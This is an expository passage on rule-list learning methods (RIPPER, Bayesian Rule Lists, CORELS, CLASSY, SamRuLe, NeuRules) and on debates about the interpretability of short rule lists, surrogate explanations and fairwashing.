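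Small datasets make the problem worse. In Fürnkranz's chess experiments with 100 training cases, IREP was 84.6 per cent accurate, against 91.8 per cent for reduced error pruning, because an unlucky split of the data could end learning too early. With 250 cases, IREP was ahead by 98.3 to 96.3 per cent. In one run of a related method that also uses a pruning set, the program deleted a correct condition because no pruning case supported it, and accuracy fell from 98.4 to 81.3 per cent. RIPPER's stopping rule reduces the risk of ending too early, but a third of a small dataset is still a weak basis for deciding which conditions to keep. Fürnkranz and Widmer themselves advised against IREP where the pattern to be learned is very specific.

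In practice, greedy search often does better than these limits suggest. In *What Do Differentiable Rule Learners Need?*, Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026) call it a limited heuristic but note that when researchers can compute the best possible model, greedy methods often find it or come close. Checking whether they do so on a particular dataset requires a method that searches over whole lists, as some of RIPPER's successors do.

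Cohen has since tried replacing the greedy search with a language model. In *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data*, Kumar, Cohen and Cohen (2026) used one to write each rule from up to 100 training cases. The rest of the program came from SLIPPER, Cohen and Singer's successor to RIPPER, which builds each rule by a similar greedy search but adds up the weighted votes of all the rules that match. When both methods had samples of 100 cases for each rule and 1,200 training cases in total, the average error on seven datasets was 22.5 per cent with the language model and 23.4 per cent with the greedy search. Kumar and colleagues attribute the difference to background knowledge, which a language model can apply when given the names of the features but FOIL's gain formula cannot use. When the greedy search could use all the training data and there were more than about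 500 cases, the language model did better only if it was given a table of the best single condition for each feature, which the greedy search had produced.

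## How later methods search for a short list as a whole

RIPPER adds rules one at a time and then revises them one at a time. Several later methods instead give each complete list a single score that combines its fit to the training data with its length, and search for the list with the best score.

The two approaches can produce different lists because the value of a rule depends on the other rules. In the loan list, rule 2 and the default both grant loans. Adding rule 2 straight after rule 1 corrects no errors, so a program that adds one rule at a time based on error counts gains nothing by including it. Rule 2 becomes useful only when rule 3 follows it, because rule 3 would otherwise refuse some applicants with a good income and little debt. A method that scores the three rules together can take this benefit into account.

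### Choosing the candidate antecedents

Most of these methods first collect a fixed set of candidate antecedents from the training data, then decide which ones to use and in what order. Researchers call these candidates "pre-mined" and usually find them with frequent itemset mining, which returns every combination of conditions that is short enough and covers enough cases.

*Interpretable classifiers using rules and Bayesian analysis* (Letham, Rudin and colleagues, 2015) used this technique to predict strokes from the records of 12,586 patients. The records covered 4,146 drugs and diagnoses, which can form more than eight million pairs. The researchers limited each antecedent to two conditions and required it to cover at least 10 per cent of the patients, which left about 2,200 candidates.

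The number of possible lists is still enormous. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, 2018) describes a problem with 122 candidates, which can form about 25 billion lists of up to five rules and about 5 × 10²⁰ lists of up to ten.

A fixed set of candidates also limits what the search can find. If each candidate must cover at least 10 per cent of patients, a perfect rule for 5 per cent of them is excluded. Numerical features must be cut into ranges before mining, so if the only income thresholds among the candidates are 30,000 and 50,000, no list can use 40,000. RIPPER avoids this restriction by trying every value in the data as a threshold.

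### Bayesian Rule Lists

Bayesian Rule Lists, a method by Letham and colleagues, scores a list by its posterior probability, which is how probable the list is given the training data. The posterior is proportional to the prior times the likelihood. The prior is the probability of the list before anyone looks at the classes in the data, and the likelihood is the probability of the observed classes if the list is right.

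The prior favours short lists with short rules. It corresponds to drawing a list at random in three steps:

- Draw the number of rules from a Poisson distribution, a standard distribution for counts, with an average that the user chooses.
- Draw the number of conditions in each rule from a second Poisson distribution, leaving out zero and any size for which no candidates remain.
- Draw an antecedent of that size, with an equal chance for every unused candidate.

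For the stroke data, Letham and colleagues set the averages to 3 rules and 1 condition.

Each rule predicts a probability for every class instead of naming one class. If the rule decides N training cases, of which N₁ belong to a given class, and there are L classes, the probability of that class is

(N₁ + 1) / (N + L).

The added numbers come from a uniform prior, which treats all probabilities as equally plausible before the data arrive. Rule 1 of the loan list was right on 34 of 40 applications, so its probability of "refuse" is 35/42, or 83 per cent, slightly less than the raw 85 per cent. The correction is larger when there is less evidence, so a rule that was right on 3 cases out of 3 gets 4/5, or 80 per cent, instead of 100 per cent.

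The same calculation gives a credible interval, a range that has a stated chance of containing the true probability. The 95 per cent interval is roughly 71 to 93 per cent for rule 1 and 42 to 75 per cent for rule 3, which was right in 18 of 30 cases. Because rule 3's interval includes 50 per cent, we cannot tell from these data whether the rule is right more often than it is wrong.

The likelihood rewards rules that separate groups with different mixes of classes. With two classes and a uniform prior, a rule that decides r cases of one class and s of the other contributes

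r! s! / (r + s + 1)!

and the likelihood of the list is the product of these numbers over all its rules, including the default. Without rule 3, the default would decide 70 applications, of which 44 deserved a loan and 26 did not. Rule 3 splits them into a group of 30, with 12 deserving, and a group of 40, with 32 deserving. The split makes the likelihood about 94 times as large.

The prior penalizes the extra rule. Suppose there are 50 candidates with one condition and the prior averages are 3 rules and 1 condition, as in the stroke study. The three-rule list then has about 1/74 of the prior probability of the two-rule list, mainly because rule 3's antecedent is one of 49 that the draw could have produced. The posterior still favours keeping rule 3, but only by about 1.3 to 1.

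There are too many lists to calculate this for each one, so the program samples them. It starts from a random list and repeatedly proposes moving, adding or removing a rule. It tends to accept changes that raise the posterior probability, but sometimes accepts one that lowers it, which lets it leave a list that no single change would improve. In the long run, it visits each list in proportion to the list's posterior probability. Letham and colleagues ran three such searches from different starting points, discarded the first half of each, and checked that the remaining halves agreed.

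The program then has to choose one list to show. The most probable list can be misleadingly short, because there are many more long lists than short ones and the prior gives each long list a smaller share. Letham and colleagues therefore considered only sampled lists whose length and average rule size were close to the averages over all the samples, and chose the most probable of those. One can also average the predictions of all the sampled lists, but the result is no longer a model a person can read.

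Training on the stroke data took about 21 minutes on one processor core. C5.0, Quinlan's later greedy tree learner, took under 3 minutes, and a random forest, which combines many trees, took almost 12 hours.

A wider search can improve accuracy, as a test on tic-tac-toe shows. The task is to tell from a finished board whether player X has won, and eight rules with three conditions each describe this perfectly. Bayesian Rule Lists found all eight rules in every run, while C5.0 reached 94 per cent accuracy and CART, another greedy tree learner, reached 90 per cent. However, Letham and colleagues had set the prior averages to eight rules per list and three conditions per rule, which match the correct answer. A user with a real dataset would not know these numbers in advance.

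Yang, Rudin and Seltzer produced a faster version, Scalable Bayesian Rule Lists, in 2017. It uses bounds to exclude unpromising lists and a software library that evaluates each list faster. The library stores each antecedent as a string of bits, one per training case, with a 1 for each case the antecedent covers. To find which cases rule 3 decides, the computer combines the strings for "covered by rule 3", "not covered by rule 1" and "not covered by rule 2", processing many cases in a single operation. Angelino and colleagues built their program on this library.

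### Falling rule lists

A doctor or lender may want the riskiest cases at the top of a rule list. Wang and Rudin introduced falling rule lists for this purpose in 2015. *Responsible Machine Learning via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2025) defines them as rule lists in which the probability of the positive class must decrease from each rule to the next. A reader looking for high-risk groups can start at the top and stop when the risk becomes acceptable.

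The loan list does not have this property. If "should be refused" is the positive class, the share of positives is 85 per cent for rule 1, 7 per cent for rule 2, 60 per cent for rule 3 and 20 per cent for the default. The rewritten version, which has only "refuse" rules above the default, comes closer. Its shares are 85 per cent for the first rule, 60 per cent for the two job rules combined and 11 per cent for the default. In a falling list, a separate rule for the 90 safest applicants could only go near the bottom.

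The falling order makes learning harder. If a program deletes a rule, the cases that rule decided pass to later rules and change their probabilities, which may then no longer fall from one rule to the next. Angelino and colleagues note that even their basic bounds fail for falling lists. *An Optimization Approach to Learning Falling Rule Lists* (2017) develops separate bounds, and its program builds many lists by picking at random among the pre-mined rules that satisfy these bounds. *Falling Trees* (2026) removes the need for pre-mined rules. Its models keep the falling order but can branch like a tree where a plain list would perform badly.

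### The CORELS objective

Sampling can find a good list but cannot prove that no better one exists. CORELS, short for Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists, is the program that Angelino and colleagues wrote to provide that proof. It minimises

R = error + λK,

where the error is the share of training cases that the list gets wrong, K is the number of rules above the default, and λ is a penalty that the user chooses. A λ of 0.01 means that each extra rule must reduce the error by more than one percentage point to be worth including. Each rule predicts the most common class among the cases it decides, so the program only has to choose the antecedents and their order.

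The full loan list has an error of 0.16. Deleting rule 3 raises the error to 0.19 and saves one λ, so rule 3 stays only if λ is below 0.03. But once rule 3 has gone, rule 2 changes no predictions, and deleting it as well saves a second λ at no cost. The full list therefore has to beat a list with rule 1 alone:

| Rules above the default | Error | R when λ = 0.01 | R when λ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
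| None: grant everyone | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Rule 1 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Rules 1 and 2 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Rules 1, 2 and 3 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.22 |

The full list is the best of the four only if λ is below 0.015. With λ = 0.02, deleting rule 3 alone makes the score worse, but deleting rules 2 and 3 together improves it. A program that tested one deletion at a time would stop at the three-rule list and miss this improvement.

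The objective counts only wrong predictions. Under Bayesian Rule Lists, rule 2 would raise a list's score even without rule 3, because it separates a group in which 93 per cent deserved loans from one in which 63 per cent did. That split corrects no errors, but it makes the observed classes more than 10,000 times as likely.

*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes other methods that translate the problem into logical formulas for a SAT solver and penalise the total number of conditions instead of the number of rules. The loan list has three rules but four conditions, so under such a penalty it would score better than rule 1 alone only if λ were below 0.01.

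### Branch and bound

CORELS arranges the possible lists as a tree. The root is the empty list, and each branch adds one antecedent. A path from the root is a prefix, meaning the first few rules of a list. With 122 candidate antecedents, the root has 122 branches, and each of those leads to 121 more.

The program avoids visiting most of this tree by using a method called branch and bound. For a given prefix, it calculates a lower bound on R for every longer list that starts with that prefix. The bound is the prefix's mistakes plus λ for each of its rules. Adding rules to the end cannot correct those mistakes, because the cases the prefix decides never reach the later rules. If the bound is no lower than the R of the best complete list found so far, the program discards the prefix and every list that starts with it.

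Suppose λ is 0.01 and the best loan list so far scores 0.19. Rules 1 and 2 make 12 mistakes on 200 cases, so their bound is 0.06 + 0.02 = 0.08, and lists that start with them are still worth exploring. If another pair of rules makes 36 mistakes, its bound is 0.18 + 0.02 = 0.20. This is worse than 0.19, so CORELS can discard every list that starts with that pair without evaluating them.

### The pruning bounds

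This basic bound is too weak to finish most searches, so CORELS adds several others.

Adding a rule to a prefix raises its bound by at least λ. Suppose λ is 0.01, the best score so far is 0.19, and a two-rule prefix has a bound of 0.185. The two-rule list could still beat the best score, but a third rule would raise the bound to at least 0.195. CORELS therefore evaluates the two-rule list and discards all its extensions.

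The penalty also limits the length of the optimal list, because λK alone cannot exceed the best score so far. If that score is 0.19 and λ = 0.01, the optimal list has at most 19 rules. At the start of the search, the limit is 1/(2λ), or 50 rules, because a list with no rules is wrong on at most half the cases.

Every rule in an optimal list must correctly classify at least a fraction λ of the training cases. Deleting a rule removes a penalty of λ and, at worst, turns all the rule's correct predictions into mistakes. If those predictions make up less than λ of the data, the list is better without the rule. With 200 applications and λ = 0.01, each rule must be right on at least 2 cases. Mining can therefore skip any antecedent that covers less than a fraction λ of the cases. When λ is small, this argument does not justify higher cut-offs, such as the 10 per cent in the stroke study.

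**Best order.** Two prefixes with the same antecedents in different orders decide the same cases, although they may make different mistakes. Rules 1 and 2 together decide 130 applications whichever comes first, and they leave the same 70 for the rules below. CORELS therefore keeps only the order whose bound is lower. For lists of up to ten rules from 1,000 candidates, this alone reduces the maximum number of prefixes by a factor of about 360,000.

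**Identical cases.** Sometimes two cases match the same candidates but have different classes. Every list gives them the same prediction, so it gets one of them wrong. If ten applicants match the same candidates and seven of them deserved a loan, any list makes at least three mistakes on them. CORELS counts these unavoidable mistakes among the cases that the prefix has not yet decided and adds them to the bound. If there were 14 such mistakes among the 70 applicants left by rules 1 and 2, the bound for that prefix would rise from 0.08 to 0.15.

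Angelino and colleagues measured the effect of each bound by switching it off, using two datasets. The first task was to predict whether a defendant would face a new charge within two years, with about 6,200 training cases, 122 candidates and λ = 0.005. The second was to predict whether police would find a weapon during a stop in New York, with about 50,700 training cases, 46 candidates and λ = 0.01.

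| Bound removed | Time on defendants | Time on police stops |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 minutes | 1.1 minutes |
| Identical cases | over 130 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Best order | 9.1 minutes | over 73 minutes |
| One more rule | 12.3 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| Minimum number of cases | 1.5 minutes | 1.2 minutes |

The two times marked "over" come from runs that the researchers stopped early. The runs on the defendants used too much memory, while those on the police stops took too long, and one needed more than two days to finish. No single bound explains the speed on both datasets. On the defendants, the bound for identical cases is the important one, probably because only 13 true-or-false features described about 6,200 people, so many people looked the same. On a laptop, CORELS evaluated 28 million prefixes for this problem in about 36 seconds. Angelino and colleagues estimated that checking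 every list of up to ten rules would take 21 million years.

The running time depends heavily on λ, since a smaller penalty allows longer lists. On the police data, the search took 0.6 seconds and gave two rules with λ at 0.04, took 70 seconds and gave three at 0.01, and took about 27 minutes and gave between six and ten at 0.0025. The number of cases matters less than the number of candidates. Angelino and colleagues ran CORELS on about 567,000 training cases, but with no more than 28 candidates. They warn that many relevant and highly correlated features could make it hard to finish proving that a list is optimal.

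### What the certificate covers

When CORELS has evaluated or excluded every prefix, it returns its best list with a certificate of optimality. The certificate guarantees only that no list made from the same candidates has a lower R on the same training data with the same λ.

The guarantee applies only to the training data, so another list may do better on new cases. It also covers only lists built from the mined candidates. In these experiments, antecedents had at most two conditions for the defendants and one for the police stops, and the researchers had divided ages into ranges beforehand. A better list might use three conditions in one rule or a different age threshold. A different λ can also change which list is optimal, as the loan example shows, and the program does not determine which λ is right.

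The certificate also depends on treating all mistakes alike. A lender who loses more from a bad loan than from a wrong refusal needs a different objective, and the CORELS list may not be optimal for it. A low R also does not show that changing a feature would change the outcome. Angelino and colleagues state that their models are not causal and that people cannot use them to make policy. Other lists may have the same score or one only slightly worse, so the certificate does not show that the chosen rules are the only good description of the data.

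CORELS spends most of its running time proving that its list is the best. On the police data with λ = 0.01, it found the best list after 0.008 seconds and spent the remaining 70 seconds ruling out alternatives. An unfinished run can therefore still be useful. If the best list so far scores 0.19 and the lowest bound among the remaining prefixes is 0.17, no list can improve the score by more than 0.02. RIPPER and the Bayesian methods don't provide such a limit.

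### Description length with several classes

CORELS as published handles two classes, though Angelino and colleagues say extending it to more is straightforward. CLASSY, which Proença and van Leeuwen published in 2020, was designed for several classes. It scores a list by description length, the measure RIPPER uses to decide when to stop. RIPPER's encoding only corrects wrong predictions, but CLASSY's rules give a probability for every class, and a case takes fewer bits to encode when the list gives its actual class a higher probability.

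This score is closely related to the Bayesian one, because a probability of 1/2ᵇ corresponds to a message of b bits. In the earlier example, rule 3 made the observed classes 94 times as likely, which shortens the message by about 6.6 bits, but it also divided the list's prior probability by 74, which lengthens the message by about 6.2 bits. Keeping the rule therefore shortens the message by less than half a bit. CLASSY uses its own codes, so its exact figures would differ. Its code for the list replaces the penalty λ that a CORELS user has to set.

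With several classes, RIPPER learns its rules in blocks, one class at a time, whereas CLASSY can place rules for different classes in any order. A CLASSY rule for hospital patients might predict 70 per cent severe, 25 per cent moderate and 5 per cent mild, so a reader can see which mistake is most likely. CLASSY scores the list as a whole, but it searches greedily, so it is not guaranteed to find the list with the best score.

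### Learning from a sample

An exact search must count cases for every prefix it evaluates, which is slow when the dataset has millions of cases. *Scalable Rule Lists Learning with Sampling* (Pellegrina and Vandin, 2024) introduced SamRuLe, which draws a random sample, runs an exact program such as CORELS on it, and returns the resulting list. Pellegrina and Vandin's contribution is to calculate how large the sample must be for this list to be nearly optimal on the full dataset.

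The danger is that one of the many possible lists looks good in the sample by luck. The risk grows with the variety of lists available, which Pellegrina and Vandin measure using the VC dimension. This is the largest number of cases that a class of models can label in every possible way. For lists with at most k rules, at most z conditions per rule, and d true-or-false features, the term for this variety in their formula is

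ω = kz ln(2ed/z) + 2,

where e is about 2.718. It grows in proportion to the total number of conditions allowed, but only with the logarithm of the number of features. The number of cases in the full dataset does not appear in the formula at all.

The user chooses two accuracy settings, θ and ε, and a confidence level. If the best possible list has an R of at most θ, the list learned from the sample has an R within εθ of it on the full data. If the best list has a higher R, the difference is at most ε times that R. For three rules, two conditions per rule, 50 features, θ = 0.2, ε = 0.1 and 95 per cent confidence, the formula gives a sample size of about 77,000 cases, whether the full dataset has one million cases or one billion. If R may be 0.1 too high instead of 0.02, about 4,300 cases are enough.

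Pellegrina and Vandin report that, on large datasets, their method ran up to two orders of magnitude faster than exact methods and about as fast as recent heuristic programs. It also found rules closer to those of the optimal list than the heuristics did. The method offers little when the dataset is already smaller than the required sample. It also reduces only the number of cases, so a problem that is hard because it has thousands of candidates remains hard.

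### Gradient-based rule lists

Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which makes many small changes to a model's numbers, each in the direction that reduces the error. This does not work directly on a rule list. Moving an income threshold from 40,000 to 40,001 usually changes no prediction, so the error stays the same and there is no direction to follow. *Neural Rule Lists* (Xu, Walter and Vreeken, 2025) solves this with NeuRules, a method that trains a softened version of a list and gradually hardens it into an ordinary one.

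A soft condition has a value between 0 and 1 instead of being true or false. For the condition that a feature x lies between a and b, the value is

1 / (1 + e^((a − x)/t) + e^((x − b)/t)),

where t, the temperature, controls how gradual the change is. Take a minimum income of 40,000 with no upper limit, measured in tens of thousands, so that a is 4. At t = 0.5, an income of 45,000 gives 0.73 and one of 35,000 gives 0.27, and a small change in the threshold alters both. At t = 0.05, the values are almost exactly 1 and 0. Lowering the temperature during training therefore turns the soft condition into a normal threshold.

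NeuRules combines a rule's conditions with a weighted harmonic mean, which is close to 0 if any condition with a substantial weight is close to 0. A weight of 0 removes a condition from the rule. In the plain harmonic mean, one false condition also makes the gradient for the others vanish, which stops the program from learning about them. Xu and colleagues add a small constant to prevent this. Without the constant, performance fell on almost every dataset, often drastically.

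Training also adjusts the order of the rules by giving each one a priority that can change. Early in training, several matching rules contribute to the prediction, with more weight on those of higher priority. As a second temperature falls, the weight shifts to the matching rule with the highest priority, until that rule alone determines the prediction. At the end, the program sorts the rules by priority to produce an ordinary rule list. It learns the thresholds, the antecedents and their order together, without pre-mined candidates.

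Xu and colleagues tested NeuRules on 28 datasets of 150 to 45,312 cases each. They give its average running time as 46 seconds in one place and 75 in another, on machines with 128 processor cores. CLASSY took under 10 seconds on average. On the 22 datasets with two classes and a limit of ten rules, the average F1 score was 0.79 for NeuRules, 0.76 for CLASSY and 0.73 for RIPPER. F1 combines the share of positive predictions that are right with the share of positive cases that the model finds, and here it is averaged over both classes.

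The gap to RIPPER comes largely from one dataset, where RIPPER scored 0.03 because it predicted the rare class for almost everyone. Without that dataset, the averages are about 0.80 and 0.77. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez expect better search algorithms to have difficulty beating greedy methods consistently, and these results are compatible with that. NeuRules has a clearer advantage where thresholds matter. On a dataset whose 20 features are all numerical, it scored 0.92, against 0.83 for the next best methods. Its score fell to 0.75 when Xu and colleagues fixed evenly spaced thresholds in advance.

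The same tests are a poor guide to how well optimal lists predict. CORELS averaged only 0.63 and failed to finish within 24 hours on seven of the 22 datasets. On a dataset of Android software with equal numbers of harmful and harmless programs, it was right half the time, no better than predicting one class for everything, while a simple greedy list was right 87 per cent of the time. A completed search should have found a much better list. Xu and colleagues limited CORELS to 10,000 iterations, whereas Angelino and colleagues' program added about 290,000 prefixes to its queue to prove that its list for the defendants was optimal. So the low scores probably come from unfinished searches.

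Scalable Bayesian Rule Lists failed to finish on four datasets with between 86 and 286 features each. It finished on the largest dataset, which had 45,312 cases but only 8 features. For methods that mine their candidates first, the number of features can be a greater obstacle than the number of cases.

NeuRules gives no certificate, and the user must set the number of rules in advance. Its rules are also longer than those of most other methods. They averaged almost eight conditions, compared with about two for RIPPER and three for CLASSY, although half of them had four or fewer.

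## The argument that a short list needs no separate explanation

A lender who uses the loan list can answer a refused applicant by handing over its four lines. The applicant can work through them, arrive at the same refusal and see which rule produced it. Many researchers conclude that a short rule list needs no separate explanation. The argument has three premises:

- A person can run the list by hand on any case.
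- Each part of the list means something to that person, as "the job has lasted under a year" does.
- The text that the person reads is the computation that makes the decision.

If all three are true, the reader already has everything that a separate account of how the model decides could provide.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, makes the best-known case for this view. Rudin helped to develop both Bayesian Rule Lists and CORELS, and the main example is a list that CORELS learned from criminal records in Florida:

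- if the person is 18 to 20 and male, predict arrest within two years
- else if the person is 21 to 23 and has 2 or 3 prior offences, predict arrest
- else if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest
- else predict no arrest

COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use in bail and parole decisions, needs more than 130 facts about each person. If clerks mistype 1 per cent of entries, about 73 per cent of COMPAS forms will contain at least one error, compared with 3 per cent of forms for a list that needs only three facts. A short list also lets a judge see what it leaves out. COMPAS ignores how serious the current charge is, and Rudin thinks many judges may not know this. Anyone who reads the four lines above can see that they don't use the charge either, and can weigh it separately. Rudin makes the separate claim that using such lists usually doesn't reduce accuracy.

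### Three senses of transparency

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, points out that researchers call models transparent for different reasons, and separates three of them:

- **Simulatability:** a person can take in the whole model at once and carry out every step of a prediction in reasonable time.
- **Decomposability:** each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation.
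- **Algorithmic transparency:** people understand the learning program well enough to prove things about it, for example that it will reach a unique solution even on new data.

A typical RIPPER list is simulatable. In Cohen and Singer's tests the lists averaged six rules, which anyone can work through in a minute or two. A list is also decomposable if its features are familiar. This is especially true of a two-class list, because each rule above the default holds on its own. RIPPER has much less algorithmic transparency, because its random splits can produce different lists and it is not guaranteed to find the best one.

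A certified CORELS list does better on this last point, because a completed search provably returns a best list for its candidates and penalty, although several may tie. The length penalty also helps with simulatability, but the certificate doesn't make a list easier to read. If RIPPER and CORELS returned the same four rules, a refused applicant would find them equally clear. The certificate matters to someone asking whether the lender could have used a shorter or more accurate list.

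The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) treats the three senses as nested, so that every simulatable model also has the other two properties. This is wrong under Lipton's definitions, as the RIPPER list shows. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) change the meaning of algorithmic transparency, applying the term to the procedure that turns an input into a prediction rather than the procedure that learns the model. Every rule list is transparent in that sense, however it was learned, so we learn little about a rule list by calling it algorithmically transparent.

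### Why a simpler explanation must disagree with its model

Rudin writes that post-hoc explanations "must be wrong". Suppose a lender uses a black box and explains it with a simple surrogate. If the surrogate gave the same prediction as the black box for every possible applicant, the lender could use the surrogate alone. Otherwise, the surrogate disagrees with the black box for some applicants, and its explanation is wrong for them.

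A surrogate's fidelity is the share of cases on which it agrees with the model it imitates. Rudin argues that a surrogate with 90 per cent fidelity gives a wrong explanation in a tenth of cases, so people can trust neither its explanations nor the black box.

The average also doesn't show where the errors fall. Suppose the loan list were secret and the lender published a surrogate that contained only rule 1 and the default. The surrogate would agree with the real list on 170 of the 200 applications, or 85 per cent, and disagree on the 30 that rule 3 refused. It would therefore be wrong for 43 per cent of the 70 refused applicants, who are the people most likely to ask for an explanation.

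Even perfect agreement between a black box and its surrogate would not show that they use the same features. Rudin gives the example of a black box that predicts arrests from age and criminal history. Both are correlated with race in the available data, so a surrogate could imitate the predictions fairly well with a rule about race. A defendant would then be told "you will be arrested because you are black", even though the black box does not use race.

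The argument about fidelity applies to explanations that make a prediction for every case. A statement that claims less can be simple and completely true. "Nobody with two or more missed payments gets a loan" is true of the loan list and covers 40 of its 70 refusals. Rudin accepts such partial reasons when they come from a readable model. If a lender refused loans under hundreds of separate rules, an applicant would need to see only one that matched. For a black box, somebody would first have to show that the statement has no exceptions, which is difficult when nobody can read the model.

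An imperfect explanation can be useful too. Lipton describes a diagnosis model that shows a doctor similar past cases, which may help the doctor without revealing how the model works. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) finds that most current methods are at best "locally reliable but globally misleading". It recommends keeping post-hoc methods but making them more interactive, so that people can contest decisions. Rudin would keep many of the same calculations but call them "summaries of predictions" or "trends".

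How much the errors matter depends on who uses the explanation. A developer can use a surrogate with 90 per cent fidelity to look for strange patterns, then test each one on the black box. An applicant who was refused usually can't run such tests, and a false reason may lead them to fix the wrong thing. Rudin's argument is therefore a strong case against using a surrogate's explanation as the reason for an individual decision, but it does not show that surrogates are useless.

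Recent papers still argue for readable models. *Medical Heuristic Learning* (2026) does so for medicine, because a post-hoc explanation does not show how the model reached its output, so even a good and stable one may not be useful in the clinic. *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026) cites a finding by Chen and colleagues that explanations of credit-scoring models become less stable as the classes become more unequal in size. This is a practical problem for lenders because most borrowers repay.

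### Long lists and partial lists

The case for short lists does not extend to rule lists in general. Lipton argues that no class of model is transparent in itself, and that an unwieldy rule list could be less transparent than a compact neural network. *How Simple Can It Get?* notes that rule lists become harder to follow as they grow. Without pruning, a learning algorithm can produce thousands of rules from a large, noisy dataset.

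Rudin agrees that size matters, citing the psychological finding that people can handle only about seven things at once, but blames the learning programs for needlessly long lists. Greedy methods may use 200 conditions where 5 would be as accurate, so Rudin's answer is to penalise length during learning, as CORELS does. This is a good reply wherever an accurate short list exists.

Some patterns have no accurate short list. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) accepts that rule learners can support even the most demanding kinds of explanation, but warns that being able to trace a decision is of limited use if the model cannot express the underlying pattern. Its example is a boundary where two features are equal. Suppose the right policy is to refuse anyone whose debt is larger than their income. A condition can only compare one feature with a fixed number, so the list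 has to approximate the boundary in steps:

- if income is under 10,000 and debt is at least 10,000, refuse
- else if income is under 20,000 and debt is at least 20,000, refuse
- and so on up to 90,000, then grant

If incomes and debts are spread evenly and independently between 0 and 100,000, these nine rules are wrong for 5 per cent of applicants. Cutting the error to 1 per cent in this way takes 49 rules. A reader could apply all 49 correctly and still not notice the one-line policy they approximate.

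A person may need to follow only one prediction, and Lipton notes that this can take much less work than understanding the whole model. Long lists benefit less from this than trees do. A tree with 1,024 leaves can reach any leaf in 10 tests, while a list of 1,024 rules, counting the default, may require a reader to check 1,023 antecedents. Falling rule lists reduce this work for predictions about the people at highest risk.

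Siala and colleagues are the most sceptical. They left rule lists out of their 2025 study of explanations for rule-based models, calling claims that lists are interpretable "harder to justify". Their reason is that finding a minimal set of facts that guarantees a list's prediction is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large example. This problem is serious for a list of hundreds of rules but much less so for a list of four.

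Other lists are short because they pass the cases that no rule covers to a black box. *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees* compares lists of this kind with trees. A person whose case goes to the black box learns only that no rule applied. *Medical Heuristic Learning* makes the related point that even when a model is interpretable, the complete predictor may not exist as logic people can run and maintain. The loan list, for example, does not include the steps that work out an applicant's income from payslips and bank records.

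### Obscure features and stand-ins

One new feature, debt minus income, would reduce the 49 rules above to one. Such features can shorten a list, but they help only readers who understand them. For this reason, Lipton's definition of decomposability excludes models with anonymous or heavily engineered inputs. Anyone can follow the rule "if component 7 is at least 0.3, refuse", but an applicant who doesn't know what component 7 measures can't tell from it why they were refused.

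A familiar feature can also stand in for another. A rule about people in new jobs will tend to pick out the young, and the Florida list uses age and prior offences, which are both correlated with race. Readers can see that race is not among the conditions, but they need data on the people concerned to tell how differently the list treats each racial group. A published list makes this check easier, because anyone with such data can apply the rules and count the results.

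The meaning of a feature can also depend on which other features are available. Lipton gives the example of flu vaccination, which may be associated with a higher or a lower risk of flu depending on whether the model also has data on old age or weak immune systems. A reader who sees only the finished rule may not know which features were available to the learning program.

### Causes, and how someone chose the list

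A readable list explains how the model makes predictions, but not why the patterns it uses exist in the world. Lipton recounts a case from Caruana and colleagues (2015), whose model predicted that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. These patients did die less often in the data, because doctors had treated them more aggressively. A rule list could state this pattern clearly as "if the patient has asthma, low risk". If a hospital used that rule to decide who needs urgent care, asthma patients would lose the treatment that had lowered their risk.

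A doctor who can read the rule is likely to object to it, whereas the same pattern could go unnoticed in a black box. But the doctor recognises the problem from medical knowledge that is not in the list, so they would probably accept a misleading rule that sounded plausible.

Causes also matter when people respond to the rules. Lipton notes that borrowers can improve their credit ratings by asking for higher credit limits, which lowers their debt ratio without making them more able to repay. With the loan list, an applicant could wait until they had held their job for a year. Rudin replies that in a well-designed system, improving one's score should mean becoming more creditworthy. That is reasonable, but designing such a system requires knowing which features affect repayment, and a list learned from past cases does not show that.

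A finished list also doesn't show how the developer chose it, including the penalty, the candidate antecedents and the rejected lists. Rudin notes that when many models fit about equally well, the data can't determine which is best, and a domain expert can pick the most sensible one. She counts this freedom as an advantage, but it also lets a developer pick the list that looks best to an outsider.

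### When the list is only a surrogate

The same four-line rule list can be a lender's actual model or a surrogate for a black box. In either case, the reader can run the list by hand and understand every condition. But a surrogate does not make the decisions, so the argument's third premise is false for it.

Mistaking a surrogate for the model can lead to false accusations. Rudin argues that this happened when the news organisation ProPublica accused COMPAS of racial bias in 2016. ProPublica fitted a simple linear model to COMPAS's scores, found that race mattered in the linear model, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. COMPAS may use only features correlated with race, combined in ways that a linear model cannot capture. Outsiders could not check this directly because COMPAS's formula is a trade secret.

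A company can also exploit the difference to make an unfair model look fair. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, call this fairwashing and tested it with rule lists. They imagined a company that faces a complaint from a group of people and has to explain its decisions to them. Their program, LaundryML, changes the CORELS objective to

(1 − β) × disagreement + β × unfairness + λK,

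where disagreement is the share of people for whom the list and the black box give different predictions, and β sets how much fairness counts. Unfairness is the difference between two groups in the share of people who get the favourable prediction. If a model approves 50 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women, its unfairness is 0.20. The program produces many high-scoring lists, from which the company can choose.

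The black boxes were two random forests, one trained on the Adult census data for 32,561 people and the other on ProPublica's data for 6,167 offenders in Florida. The sensitive feature was sex in the census data and race in the ProPublica data. For each dataset, the researchers generated 50 lists under each of 12 settings. They kept those with at most half the forest's unfairness and chose the one with the highest fidelity.

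| Dataset | Forest's unfairness | List's unfairness | List's fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.13 | 0.058 | 90.8% |
| ProPublica | 0.17 | 0.080 | 74.8% |

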